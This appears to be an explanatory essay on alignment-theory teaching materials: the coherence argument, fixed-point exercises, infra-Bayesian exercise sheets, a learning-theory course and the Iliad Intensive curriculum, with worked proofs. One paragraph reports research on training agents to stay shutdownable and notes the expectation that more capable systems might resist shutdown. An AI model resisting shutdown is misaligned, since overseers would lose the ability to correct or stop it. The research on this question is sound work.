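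The dispute resurfaced in 2026, when Lang, Udell and Gietelink Oldenziel released *The Iliad Intensive Course Materials*. The materials included the coherence argument in nearly its original form: an agent that reliably avoids dominated strategies must behave as if a utility function represented its preferences. A commenter, apparently Thornley himself, was surprised to see this and no reference to the 2023 rebuttal. He thought the controversy had mostly been resolved in the rebuttal's favour. A separate module of the course does cover what happens when an agent violates particular axioms.

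Someone replied that the rebuttal was true and important, but that people believe the conclusion for a different reason. They find the axioms plausible in practice, because for many tasks people want done, such as making a profit, one can rank any two outcomes. The person replying then asked for concrete examples of agents that would do such tasks well while remaining shutdownable, much as the commenter in 2023 had asked for a realistic case. The mathematical objection is now more widely accepted, but whether advanced AI will maximise expected utility is still open, so somebody writing an answer key today could fairly include only the objection.

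### Which explanations hold up?

A shortage of settled results is only part of the problem. It can also be hard to tell which points are settled. The circular money pump is about seventy years old, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is older. Even the disputed part of the coherence argument contains settled points, such as what each theorem assumes. Yet Thornley thinks the mistaken premise went uncorrected for more than a decade, although anybody could have looked up the theorems. If he is right, a conscientious teacher writing an answer key in 2015 would probably have marked the mistake as correct.

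Expert disagreement is a more serious obstacle for conceptual claims. Mathematicians disagree too, but they can usually locate a faulty step and then agree that it is faulty. Thornley, for example, conceded the correction to his rule in a single reply. On the wider question, Wentworth reversed his answer within four years. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) broadly defended an earlier objection by the AI researcher Rohin Shah that one can describe any behaviour as maximising some utility function. Its author later added a note doubting that the post's two central definitions were useful.

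Choosing definitions is also difficult in theoretical work. Suppose an agent pays to swap vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. Thornley points out that the agent is wasting its money if its preferences are about flavours, but not if they are about sequences of trades. The exercise with A, B and C has an answer because its author has already decided what the preferences are about. A proof can show that a conclusion follows from the definitions, but not that the definitions describe the AI systems people are worried about.

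Conceptual answers take longer to mark than proofs. A proof that differs from the model solution may need a competent reader to check it, but good answers to a conceptual question are harder to list in advance, so the marker has to know the arguments, the replies to them, and the replies to those replies. Thornley did much of this work himself in the discussion of the coherence argument, where he answered one objection after another.

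Researchers can check a theorem without feedback from the world, but they can only partly test predictions about advanced AI. In one comment, Thornley mentions experiments he ran with collaborators, in a simple setting, on whether agents can learn not to give up anything to change how long they run before shutdown. Such experiments can show whether training produces the gaps he wants, but not whether a much more capable system would keep those gaps or close them, as Wentworth and Lorell expect. As AI systems become more capable, researchers should be able to test more of these predictions directly.

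All five explanations therefore apply to conceptual claims to some degree. For theorems, the main difficulty is choosing the definitions, and a lesser one is the time it takes to mark unusual proofs.

### Could a teacher mark the reasoning instead?

Philosophy and law teachers face the same difficulty and set exercises anyway. A law student may have to argue for either side of a case that no court has decided, and a philosophy student may write an essay on free will. Their teachers mark the quality of the argument. Perhaps exercises on the coherence argument could be marked the same way.

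MIT OpenCourseWare's *Problem Set 6* (2019), from a philosophy course called Paradox and Infinity, states a rule for marking answers. For most questions that require a justification, marks depend on both the answer and the reasons. Some of the course's problem sets also have questions without clear answers, which are marked entirely on the reasons. The teacher thinks it should be clear whether the reasons are good even when it is unclear whether the answer is correct.

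One question in Problem Set 6, which is about probability, moves from calculation to judgement much as the coherence argument does. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and wins 2ⁿ dollars if the first head comes on toss n. Students first calculate the expected winnings. The chance that the first head comes on toss n is 1/2ⁿ, so each possible value of n contributes (1/2ⁿ) × 2ⁿ = 1 dollar, and the total is infinite. Students then apply a standard assumption of decision theory, that one should be willing to pay any amount below the expected winnings, which implies that a player should pay any finite sum for one game. Finally, they must say whether the assumption gives the right result here and explain their answer.

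That last part is worth 5 marks out of 100. Nearly all the other marks are for questions with definite answers, which give students practice with the concepts before they have to criticise them.

This kind of marking needs principles that students and markers share. The problem set starts with a list of them, and students have to justify their answers from that list. In one question, students have to give the objective probability that the top card of a shuffled pack is the three of hearts, and the credence, or degree of belief, they should have in it. The credence is 1/52. The set defines objective probability as the credence of a perfectly rational agent who knows everything about the past. Such an agent would know how the shuffle came out, so the objective probability is either 0 or 1. If a student answered 1/52 to both, a marker could point to the definition the student missed.

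The principles can be open to dispute. The list includes the Principle of Indifference, according to which people should give equal credence to possibilities when they have no more reason to believe one than another. The teacher warns that it leads to absurd results, but allows it as a last resort because nobody has a clear replacement. Alignment teachers could be equally open about objections to the completeness axiom.

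Someone also has to mark the answers. MIT limits each answer to 150 words, not counting calculations and proofs, which keeps marking manageable and forces students to choose their best reason. A person studying alignment alone has nobody to mark their answers, however short. They could compare their answer with a model answer, but a bad argument may resemble the model more closely than a good one does.

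Different markers would also have to give similar marks to the same answer. A course could test this by having two people mark a batch of essays separately. They might well disagree about essays on the coherence argument. If an essay relied on Thornley's description of an agent with incomplete preferences, Thornley would have accepted that as a sufficient example, but Yudkowsky would still have asked for one. Philosophy and law have the same problem, but they have many experienced teachers and long-standing conventions about what a competent answer must address.

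Course authors can avoid some of this disagreement by asking narrower questions. For example, they could ask whether a trader can exploit an agent that prefers A to B and B to C but has a preferential gap between A and C, and whether the answer changes if the agent knows which offers are coming.

If the agent doesn't know in advance what trades it will be offered, it may choose C over A, pay a penny to swap C for B, and pay another to swap B for A, ending up two pennies poorer than if it had chosen A at the start. If it does know, it can see that choosing C will lead to A minus two pennies, so it chooses A. Thornley accepted both parts of this answer in the discussion of his post, and added that he had become less confident that advanced AI systems would know their trades in advance. A learner could check both parts without help, and would learn how much the argument depends on foresight.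 But there is no answer key for how much foresight an advanced AI system would have.

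## What do the mathematical problem sets for agent foundations teach?

Answers to pure mathematics problems can be checked without knowing how advanced AI will behave. Agent foundations has had a problem set of this kind since November 2018, when Scott Garrabrant, the MIRI researcher known for logical induction, posted *Fixed Point Exercises*. People sometimes asked him what mathematics to study for agent foundations. He suggested either taking the introductory course in every subfield, because he had found later courses much less helpful, or learning enough mathematics to understand all the fixed-point theorems. He thought these answers were very similar, since fixed-point theorems come up all over mathematics.

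Sam Eisenstat helped Garrabrant develop the exercises. Participants in AISFP, a summer fellows programme linked to MIRI, tested them and caught errors. The contents page of the sequence, *Fixed Points*, gives the number of exercises as about 30, but there are 36. The first set is topological and the second is about diagonal arguments. The third covers fixed points found by applying a function repeatedly, as with the Bellman equation in reinforcement learning.

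A *fixed point* of a function f is an input x that the function leaves unchanged, meaning f(x) = x. Suppose a pollster announces that a share p of voters will turn out, and some people stay at home when they hear that turnout will be high. If the actual turnout is 0.9 − 0.5p, announcing 80 per cent produces a turnout of 50 per cent, but announcing 60 per cent produces a turnout of 60 per cent. The pollster's forecast is accurate only at a fixed point. An agent has the same problem if it predicts its own behaviour, or the behaviour of other agents that are predicting it.

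### From a coloured path to Brouwer's theorem

The first exercise starts with a row of dots, each joined to the next by an edge. The learner colours every dot blue or green, with the leftmost blue and the rightmost green, and has to prove that an odd number of edges join dots of different colours. For example, the row blue, blue, green, blue, green has three such edges.

We can prove this by reading the row from left to right. The colour changes at each two-coloured edge and nowhere else. An even number of changes would bring it back to blue, but the row ends in green, so the number of changes is odd.

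The next exercise is to prove the intermediate value theorem: if a continuous function f is negative at 0 and positive at 1, it must equal zero somewhere in between. We divide the interval into n equal steps and colour each dividing point blue if f is negative there and green otherwise. The left end is blue and the right end is green, so some step has one end of each colour. This two-coloured step may jump about as n grows, but the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem, which Garrabrant lets learners assume, guarantees that we can pick out a sequence of such steps that closes in on a single point x. There are both blue and green points as close to x as we like, so by continuity f(x) can't be positive or negative and must be zero.

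The learner can use this to prove that any continuous function f from the interval [0, 1] to itself has a fixed point, which is Brouwer's fixed-point theorem in one dimension. The difference f(x) − x is at least zero when x is 0 and at most zero when x is 1, so it equals zero somewhere. The pollster can therefore always find an accurate forecast if turnout varies continuously with the announcement.

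One reader couldn't see why the intermediate value theorem needed colours, and another pointed out that repeatedly halving the interval is enough. The colours become useful in two dimensions. In the fourth exercise, the learner divides a large triangle into small ones and colours every vertex red, blue or green, with no red on the bottom edge, no green on the left edge and no blue on the right edge. The learner then has to prove Sperner's lemma, that an odd number of the small triangles have all three colours.

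In a short proof, we call every edge between a blue vertex and a green one a door. A small triangle with all three colours has exactly one door, and any other small triangle has none or two. We then add up the doors of all the small triangles. Each door inside the large triangle belongs to two small triangles, so these doors contribute an even number. A door on the outside belongs to only one, and it must be on the bottom edge, because the left edge has no green and the right edge has no blue. The bottom edge runs from a blue corner to a green corner without any red, so it is the row of dots from the first exercise and has an odd number of doors. The total is therefore odd, so an odd number of small triangles have exactly one door.

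Brouwer's theorem for a triangle follows from this. Suppose f moves the points of an equilateral triangle continuously, without taking any outside. A point's distances from the three edges add up to the same total wherever it is, so a point that moves must get closer to at least one edge. We colour it red if it gets closer to the bottom edge, green for the left edge and blue for the right, choosing freely if two colours apply. A point on the bottom edge can't get closer to it, so it isn't red. The same goes for the other edges, so the colouring obeys Sperner's rules. As we divide the triangle more finely, the three-coloured triangles close in on a point that f takes no further from any edge. Because the distances have a constant total, none of them can have shrunk either, so the point has not moved.

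*Sperner's Lemma and Brouwer's Fixed-Point Theorem* (Shapiro, 2015) also proves the theorem for triangles using Sperner's lemma, so a learner who gets stuck can consult an independent proof.

The topological set ends with Kakutani's theorem, which covers functions that jump. Suppose everybody votes if the pollster announces a turnout below 50 per cent, and nobody votes if the pollster announces a higher one. No forecast above or below 50 per cent is accurate. Kakutani's theorem applies if any turnout from 0 to 100 per cent is possible when the pollster announces exactly 50 per cent. That announcement can then be right.

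In *Fixed Point Discussion*, a follow-up to the exercises, Garrabrant lists where MIRI researchers have used these theorems. They used Kakutani's theorem to construct *reflective oracles*, which are imaginary devices that answer questions about what programs will probably do, including programs that consult the oracle. A program could ask the oracle whether it will output 1 with probability above one half, and then do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. This creates the same kind of jump as in the pollster example, but there is no contradiction if the oracle answers at random so that the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half.

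"Logical Induction" uses Brouwer's theorem to construct logical inductors, which are reasoners that assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. The probabilities work like prices in a betting market, and the traders' bets depend on the prices. The theorem guarantees that there are prices at which the day's bets can make at most a negligible profit.

These theorems guarantee that a fixed point exists without showing how to choose one. In the eighth exercise, learners have to find a family of functions that changes continuously but for which any choice of fixed points has a sudden jump. One answer is f(x) = 1/(1 + e^(10(t − x))), where t runs from 0 to 1. When t is 0, the only fixed point is very close to 1, and when t is 1, the only one is very close to 0. When t is around one half, the function has three fixed points, but the one near 1 does not change gradually into the one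 near 0 as t increases.

Garrabrant warns that applications have the same problem. Kakutani's theorem shows that games have Nash equilibria, in which no player would gain by changing strategy alone. But a game can have several equilibria, they are hard to compute, and the theorem gives players no reason to expect one over another.

### The diagonal argument

In the second set, learners start by proving that a list of true/false functions on a set S, with one function for each member of S, can't contain all such functions. Suppose the members of S are 1, 2 and 3, and the list is f₁, f₂, f₃:

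| Function | At 1 | At 2 | At 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | true | false | true |
| f₂ | true | true | false |
| f₃ | false | false | false |
| d (not on the list) | false | false | true |

The diagonal entries, f₁(1), f₂(2) and f₃(3), are true, true and false. Swapping each of them gives d, which differs from f₁ at 1, from f₂ at 2 and from f₃ at 3. With three members we could have counted the eight possible functions instead, but the argument also works when S is infinite.

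The argument depends on the fact that swapping true and false has no fixed point, meaning that it leaves neither value unchanged. Learners then run the argument in reverse. Suppose a list indexed by S contains every function from S to some set T, and write g_s for the function listed under s. Take any function f from T to itself, and let d(s) = f(g_s(s)). The list is complete, so d is on it, say under k. Then g_k(k) = d(k) = f(g_k(k)), so g_k(k) is a fixed point of f. This is a version of Lawvere's fixed-point theorem.

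The same argument works for computer programs. No program can generate a complete list of the programs that answer true or false to every input, because swapping the answers on the diagonal would give another such program that isn't on the list. Suppose a program could solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop on a given input. We could then make a complete list by treating every string of symbols as a program. For each input, we would first check whether the program stops. If it does, we run it and answer true if its output is "true" and false otherwise. If it doesn't stop, we answer false. Since a complete list is impossible, no program can solve the halting problem.

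In another exercise, learners write a program that prints its own source code. One solution in Python is `s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)`. The string `s` is a template for the whole program with one gap, which the program fills with the template itself. Learners can check their answer by running it and comparing the output with the code. Garrabrant thinks such programs help explain why it makes sense at all for an agent to reason about itself.

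Arithmetic allows the same trick, because one can encode sentences as numbers and so write a sentence that refers to itself. Learners use this to prove Löb's theorem about Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. If the axioms prove "if ψ is provable, then ψ", they also prove ψ itself. Writing □ψ for "ψ is provable", the proof goes as follows:

1. By the self-reference trick, there is a sentence χ that is provably equivalent to "if □χ, then ψ".
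2. Suppose χ is provable. Then "if □χ, then ψ" is provable too. So is □χ, because arithmetic can verify its own proofs. Together they give a proof of ψ. Arithmetic is strong enough to carry out this reasoning, so it proves "if □χ, then □ψ".
3. By assumption, arithmetic proves "if □ψ, then ψ". Combining this with step 2, it proves "if □χ, then ψ".
4. That sentence is equivalent to χ, so arithmetic proves χ, and therefore also □χ. By step 3, it proves ψ.

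This is a problem for an agent that wants to trust its own future reasoning, or that of a successor that reasons the same way. The agent would like to prove that anything it proves is true. But if it could prove this about every sentence, then by Löb's theorem it would prove every sentence, including false ones. Researchers call this the *Löbian obstacle*.

Löb's theorem can also help agents cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose two programs play it after reading each other's code, and each cooperates if it can find a proof that the other will. If there is a proof that both cooperate, each program will find a proof that the other cooperates, and so will cooperate itself. Arithmetic can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it proves that both cooperate,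 and they do.

### How close do the exercises come to research?

One of the diagonal exercises differs only slightly from a research problem. In it, learners prove that no space X has a continuous map onto the space of all continuous functions from X to a circle. The diagonal argument applies because rotating a circle slightly moves every point, so the rotation is a continuous function with no fixed point.

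The proof fails if we replace the circle with the interval [0, 1], because Brouwer's theorem guarantees that every continuous function from the interval to itself has a fixed point. Garrabrant's sequence lists the existence of a suitable X for the interval as an open problem in decision theory. We can think of X as a space of agents, each of which cooperates with some probability when it meets another agent. If the map exists, then for every continuous way of responding to agents, some agent in X responds that way.

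No manifold (a space that looks like ordinary flat space close up) will work. According to *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (2025), a paper by McCallum connects Lawvere's theorem to Brouwer's by giving one set of points two different topologies, but the result needs extra conditions and doesn't apply to all topological spaces. *The Countable Reals* (2024) derives Brouwer's theorem from Lawvere's in a non-standard mathematical universe where all the real numbers can be listed. The circle exercise works as an exemplar in Kuhn's sense, because somebody who has done it can at least understand what these mathematicians are trying to do and why the obvious argument fails.

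### An exercise sheet for infra-Bayesianism

At least one other problem set follows Garrabrant's format. In September 2022 Diffractor, the pen name of the researcher Alex Appel, posted *Infra-Exercises, Part 1*, which introduces the mathematics behind *infra-Bayesianism*. Jack Parker, Connall Garrod and Thomas Larsen added definitions, commentary and proof sketches to the sheet. Diffractor's earlier posts on infra-Bayesianism were difficult to read, and Diffractor thought that people could learn only so much by reading about a theory without applying it.

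Many results about learning assume that one of the learner's hypotheses describes the world exactly. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy argue that this is unrealistic for an agent that is part of the world, since the world contains the agent and possibly other agents that are more complex. In their theory, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, so it can leave some matters open. The agent evaluates each plan by the worst case in the set.

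Suppose a coin's chance of landing heads is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.6, and the agent knows nothing more about it. A bet that pays 1 dollar on heads is worth at least 30 cents on average. A bet that pays 1 dollar on tails is worth at least 40 cents, because the chance of tails could be as low as 0.4. These minimums add up to 70 cents, but someone who holds both bets always gets exactly 1 dollar. The two worst cases can't both happen, because the worst case for one bet is the best case for the other.

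More generally, let V(a, b) be the worst-case value of a bet that pays a dollars on heads and b on tails. The worst case is always at one end of the range, so V(a, b) is the smaller of 0.3a + 0.7b and 0.6a + 0.4b. We can also recover the range from V. If the chance of heads is p, the bet is worth pa + (1 − p)b, and for any p in the range this is never below V(a, b). Applying this to the bets (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives p ≥ 0.3 and 1 − p ≥ 0.4, so p is between 0.3 and 0.6.

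The sheet's main result, the Fundamental Theorem of Inframeasures, generalises this by showing that certain sets of measures correspond exactly to certain ways of valuing bets. A measure is like a probability distribution, but its total need not be 1.

The sheet reaches this result in small steps. Learners start with functions on a line and show that a concave function, whose graph never bends upwards, is the lower edge of all the straight lines above it. V is an example, since it is the smaller of two linear functions. They then add conditions, such as that the function never decreases, and show that the lines must satisfy them too. Next they use functions instead of numbers as inputs, and work out which extra conditions guarantee that a way of valuing bets comes from a measure. Finally, they combine these results and find that they have derived the worst-case rule. One solver responded,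 "Oh hey, worst case selection! That's neat."

The sheet is worse at explaining why anyone would want these objects. By the sixth problem, learners are working with a measure plus a constant. An example in Diffractor and Kosoy's introduction shows what the constant is for.

An agent watches a fair coin land, says "heads" or "tails", and gets a reward. It may be in either of two environments. In the first, the reward is 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the second, if the coin lands tails, the agent gets 0.5 whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, the agent gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

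If the coin lands tails, the agent clearly should say "tails". If it plans to say "tails" after heads too, its expected reward is 0.5 in the first environment and 0.75 in the second. If it plans to say "heads" after heads, its expected reward is 1 in the first and 0.25 in the second. The first plan has the better worst case, 0.5 rather than 0.25, so the agent plans to say "tails" however the coin lands.

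Now the coin lands heads. Either word will earn 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so an agent that considered only the worst case from here on would have no reason to keep to its plan. The agent can avoid this by remembering what it expected to earn from the half of the cases where the coin landed tails, which was 0.5 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second. When it adds these constants back, it gets the original comparison and says "tails".

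Diffractor acknowledged that the exercises contained less motivation and philosophy than the posts. But Diffractor and Kosoy no longer recommend those posts as an introduction, because the notation is obsolete. They now refer beginners to Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, which begins with the motivation and a summary of reinforcement learning theory.

In 2022, Diffractor promised to release more sheets, even if they were unpolished. LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism* page lists posts up to late 2025 but includes only Part 1. Diffractor had earlier said that one obstacle was that the exercises weren't well calibrated for difficulty. Finding out how to fix them required someone to work through all of them, which few people did.

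Other people have also found this sort of teaching material hard to write. In *Lessons from a failed ambitious alignment program*, an organiser reports that research guides were "much, much, much harder" to write than expected, which delayed the programme. It had attracted 298 applicants, and about 15 people took part. The organiser plans to begin next time with a reading list and links, including one to Diffractor's sheet.

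### The 2025 learning-theory course

A later course gave learners a teacher as well as problems. In January 2025 Gergely, from the organisation ALTER, and Kōshin, from the Monastic Academy, announced a six-week online course in learning theory, which studies how much data a learner needs and what guarantees it can have. Each week would include a one-hour lecture, a one-hour discussion and a problem set taking about two hours. They built the course around problem sets because, in their experience, these were what enabled people to use the material.

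The idea came from a question set that Gergely wrote for a 2024 workshop. They then decided to teach the mathematics needed to answer it, but realised that this would take much longer than six weeks, so they planned a trial covering the early topics. The full programme would run from classical learning theory to embedded agency and infra-Bayesianism.

Applicants needed roughly the mathematical skill of a university maths major, but not a degree. They had to answer two entry questions, one fairly easy and one hard, so that the organisers could choose people of similar ability and set the level of the course. The fee was $200, but with money from ARIA, a British government research agency, the organisers offered to refund $25 for each week attended and the last $50 on completion.

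The organisers reported a promising number of applications. *Lectures on statistical learning theory for alignment* links to the lecture notes, assignments, and recordings of the lectures and homework discussions, so people can now take much of the course alone. But there were no plans to run it again, and the organisers did not publish how many people finished or what they did next.

### Can learners check their own proofs?

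Most of these problems are complete as stated and have known answers, which are the first two conditions for a textbook exercise. But Garrabrant expected some of his questions to be wrong and offered to fix them, and he corrected one after a reader pointed out that it was probably misstated. A few tasks, such as reflecting on how the exercises relate to one another, have no definite answer.

The sets also meet the third condition, at least for learners who can write proofs. Garrabrant asked readers to hide their solutions behind spoiler tags, and they posted many, some very different from one another. One reader's proof of Sperner's lemma used calculus unnecessarily, but it also showed something about the orientation of the triangles. For the infra-Bayesian sheet, one reader posted proofs for most of the problems in the comments, and another put complete solutions on a blog and asked people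 to "nitpick them to death". Learners can compare their attempts with these solutions, although a correct proof may be very different from the posted one.

People with less experience of proofs have a harder time. One commenter on the infra-Bayesian sheet suggested adding a guide to proofs, because learners without a background in mathematics might get hopelessly stuck or think they had proved something when they hadn't. A gap in a proof is much easier to miss than a failed unit test, unless the learner writes the proof in a language that a computer can check. The comments under Garrabrant's exercises, for example, worked as an answer check for one reader because another person had read his proof carefully and raised an objection. He accepted that the objection broke his proof and didn't yet know how to repair it.

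The prerequisites are a problem even for learners who know what a proof is. The exercises draw on logic, set theory, topology and computability. Garrabrant thought they needed little more than a first course in each subject, and that web searches would fill most gaps, but those courses add up to a lot of mathematics. One reader used the exercises in place of a textbook list, searching for each unfamiliar term to find out which subject it came from. Garrabrant had suggested this use, as a goal for learning introductory mathematics, but it is a slow way to find out whether one likes agent foundations.

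### Did solvers go on to do research?

The fourth condition, that researchers use the skill, is the hardest to assess. Garrabrant wrote that the exercises "aren't directly connected to AI safety", though he thought them quite useful preparation for agent foundations. They teach theorems that MIRI researchers have used, and they give practice in proving things. They give less practice in formalisation, because the definitions are already supplied. Somebody had to think of describing an oracle's answers as a fixed point before Kakutani's theorem could help. The infra-Bayesian sheet does slightly better, because learners have to work out which conditions a definition needs.

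Some learners doubted that the exercises were relevant to alignment. One who reached Sperner's lemma in higher dimensions asked for a hint, because learning more geometry seemed far from mathematics useful for AI risk. Another found the exercises "really quite helpful" and preferred their proof of Brouwer's theorem to the usual one, but doubted that they would help with alignment.

There is little evidence about what solvers did afterwards. Neither Garrabrant's posts nor Diffractor's include a follow-up on the people who tested the exercises. Viktoria Malyasova, who tested the infra-Bayesian sheet, posted an article about fixed points in population games in March 2023, six months after the sheet came out. But Malyasova had already posted an explanation of a theorem about Bayesian beliefs in April 2022, before the sheet was public, so the later article is weak evidence that the exercises made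 the difference. When somebody asked under Garrabrant's post how long it would take to learn to read MIRI's technical papers, a reader replied that they had started from a similar level that year and could now make their way through logical induction, but they had done this before the exercises appeared.

Even good exercises might not have produced many researchers in infra-Bayesianism, because there were few places for them. In *Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme*, Kosoy (2025) proposed taking two to four people for a summer, most of them probably doctoral students or postdocs who had already proved original theorems. Interest was modest, and Kosoy cancelled the programme for lack of funding and directed would-be applicants to a fellowship elsewhere. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy also asked for money to hire a third researcher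 to join Kosoy and Diffractor, but raised none.

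## What does the Iliad Intensive teach, and does it close the gap?

Garrabrant's and Diffractor's exercises each cover a fairly narrow range of mathematics, and most people work through them without a teacher. The Iliad Intensive is a taught course that covers much more. Iliad, an umbrella group for applied mathematics in AI alignment, runs the course and compares it to ARENA, but tells applicants to "expect more math and less coding".

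The course normally lasts four weeks, with a different module every weekday from 10am to 6pm. Iliad counts about six and a half hours of each day as learning, or 130 hours in total. Students attend lectures, read papers, hold discussions, and solve mathematical and coding exercises alone or in pairs.

Iliad chose 16 of 40 applicants for the first course, held in London in April 2026. It looked mainly for mathematical expertise, which usually comes from a degree in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science. But it told one prospective applicant that two calculus courses, a probability course, and some self-taught linear algebra and real analysis would probably have been enough in April.

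On 11 May 2026, Lang and colleagues released the course materials, which about 20 people helped develop. The materials include mathematical exercises with solutions, lecture notes and coding problems. One stated aim was to let people study independently, so the exercises also have to work for people who never attend the course.

### How much of the course is mathematics?

Iliad planned 20 modules in five clusters for April and released 19. The table sorts them by the main kind of work described in Iliad's summary of each.

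| Cluster | Mainly mathematics | Mainly code | Mainly survey and discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Reward learning theory | – | Introduction to alignment; alignment in practice |
| Learning | Principles of learning; singular learning theory; training dynamics; data attribution | – | Mysteries of deep learning |
| Interpretability | Computational mechanics; abstractions and latents | Machine learning engineering; mechanistic interpretability | – |
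| Agency | Reinforcement learning (proof option); idealised agency; agent foundations; world models | Reinforcement learning (coding option) | – |
| Safety guarantees | Debate; steganography and backdoors; worst-case interpretability | – | – |

Thirteen modules are mainly mathematical, two are mainly coding, three survey a subject, and one gives students a choice. This sorting is rough; for example, the day on mechanistic interpretability ends with a group discussion of critiques of the field. A mathematical module doesn't necessarily consist of proofs. Iliad mentions proving or showing a particular result in its summaries of only five modules: reward learning theory, reinforcement learning, idealised agency, debate, and steganography.

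### One subject, taught by proof and by code

The most direct comparison between the two kinds of exercise is in reinforcement learning. In April, students could choose between a sheet of proofs and ARENA's introductory day on the subject, in which learners write programs. Both are about how much reward an agent can expect.

An agent's *state* is the situation it is in. The *value* of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from then on, with later rewards counting for less. If the discount is 0.9, each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, so a reward two steps later counts for 0.81 of its size.

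Suppose there is only one state, and the agent gets a reward of 1 at every step. The state's value V is the reward now plus 0.9 times the value from the next step on. The agent will still be in the same state then, so V = 1 + 0.9V, which gives V = 10. The equation V = 1 + 0.9V is a simple Bellman equation.

We can also reach the answer by guessing. We put a guess into the right-hand side of the equation, take the result as the next guess, and repeat. Starting from 0, we get 1, then 1.9, then 2.71. The error starts at 10 and falls to 9, 8.1 and 7.29, so each update multiplies it by 0.9. After n updates the error is 10 × 0.9ⁿ, which first falls below 0.1 at n = 44.

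The same thing happens when there are many states and the agent moves between them at random. Suppose the agent follows a fixed *policy*, which is a rule for choosing actions. Let r(s) be its expected reward in state s, P(s, s′) the chance that it moves from s to s′, and γ the discount, which is less than 1. An update T turns a guess V into a new guess TV:

(TV)(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P(s, s′)V(s′)

Here the sum runs over all the states s′. Now take any two guesses V and W, and let D be the largest difference between them in any state. When we subtract one update from the other, the rewards cancel:

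(TV)(s) − (TW)(s) = γ Σ P(s, s′)(V(s′) − W(s′))

The sum on the right is an average of differences of size at most D, so the updated guesses differ by at most γD. A function like T that brings every pair of inputs closer by a fixed factor is called a *contraction*.

This implies that the Bellman equation has only one solution. If V and W were both solutions, the update would leave them unchanged, so D would be at most γD, which is possible only if D is zero. Repeated updates also approach the solution from any starting guess, because each update multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Garrabrant's third set of exercises covers the same kind of fixed point.

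Iliad's students also derive an exact formula for the values. If we write the values as a list V, the rewards as a list r and the chances as a table P, the Bellman equation becomes V = r + γPV. Solving for V gives V = (I − γP)⁻¹r, where I is the identity matrix. For example, suppose γ is 0.9 and an agent alternates between state A, which gives a reward of 1, and state B, which gives nothing. Then V(A) = 1 + 0.9V(B) and V(B) = 0.9V(A), so V(A) is about 5.26 and V(B) about 4.74.

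Students who choose the coding option write programs for small grid worlds, in which an agent moves from square to square. One task is policy evaluation, or computing the value of every square under a given policy. A program can do this by repeatedly applying the update to every square until the values almost stop changing. Students could check their program on the one-state world, where the answer should be close to 10.

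That check could reveal a mistake that the proof explains. Suppose the program stops when an update changes the value by less than 0.1. In the one-state world this happens at the 23rd update, when the value is still about 0.89 too low. Each update removes only a tenth of the error, so the remaining error is nine times the last change. In general, the remaining error is at most γ/(1 − γ) times the largest change in the last update. Somebody who has only written the code can see that the answer is wrong, but knowing the proof would also let them work out how strict the stopping rule has to be.

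Writing code has an advantage over writing proofs for *Q-learning*, a method for agents that don't know how their actions affect the world. After each step, the agent slightly adjusts its estimate of how good the action was. Students who choose the proofs show that the estimates converge to the right values. The standard theorem assumes that the agent keeps trying every action in every state and that the adjustments shrink at a suitable rate. Real programs run for a limited time, often with adjustments of a fixed size, so the theorem doesn't establish how good the estimates will be on a particular run. Students who choose the code can check this by comparing their program's estimates with the exact values.

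Both options therefore have a good answer check, but it is easy to set proofs in reinforcement learning, and university teachers were already doing so. Ben-Gurion University's *Homework Set #2* has students prove that the Bellman update is a contraction with a unique fixed point. *Correction TD 1* (Pesquerel, Maillard and Saux, 2021) gives a solution to a similar exercise, and *4. Exercise Sheet* (Döring, Schmidt and Wille, 2026) has students put the Bellman equation in matrix form. The choice between proofs and code also has a precedent. *Tutorial 1* (Kurin and Vuorio, 2021) let Oxford students who were more interested in theory try some optional derivations instead of coding. The modules on agency are a harder test of whether people can write exercises for alignment theory, because fewer textbooks cover the material.

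### What can students prove about an ideal agent?

Half of the module on idealised agency is about AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that can learn to act in any environment a computer could simulate. AIXI considers all such environments, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it exactly, but people can prove theorems about it.

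Iliad teaches this half through self-contained exercises that closely follow the book *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Students prove that the best achievable value is well defined and that some policy achieves it. They then work toward three main results.

One result is that AIXI's predictions converge to the truth about the consequences of what it actually does. If we leave out the actions for simplicity, AIXI's prediction ξ is a weighted average of the predictions of all the environments it considers. If the true environment μ has weight w, then ξ(x) ≥ wμ(x) for any series of observations x, because the other environments can only add to the total. *AIXI and universal intelligence* includes a version of this inequality as an exercise.

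If w is 1/1,000, μ never gives the observations more than 1,000 times the probability that AIXI gave them. If we measure prediction error by the loss, as in the induction-head exercise, AIXI's total loss exceeds μ's by at most ln 1,000, or about 6.9, however long it runs. The expected excess at each step is never negative, so it must shrink towards zero to keep the total from passing 6.9. But AIXI learns only about what it tries, so its predictions about actions it never takes could stay wrong forever.

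Another result is that deterministic environments can't fool AIXI. The last is that AIXI can learn to perform well wherever learning is possible. Learning is not always possible. For example, if an agent must choose between a door that leads to endless reward and one that leads to none, with no clue which is which and no way back, no strategy guarantees that it will do well.

Suppose there are two possible worlds, and some strategy comes within 0.01 of the best possible average reward in both. A simplified AIXI gives each world equal weight and maximises its expected reward across the two, so its shortfall, averaged over the two worlds, is also at most 0.01. It can't beat the best possible reward in either world, so it falls short by at most 0.02 in each. If the strategy's shortfall approaches zero in both worlds as the run gets longer, AIXI's must too.

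The other half of the module is about when we can represent an agent's preferences by a utility function, by expected utility, or by expected discounted reward. Students study axioms that are necessary and sufficient for each representation, and what happens without them.

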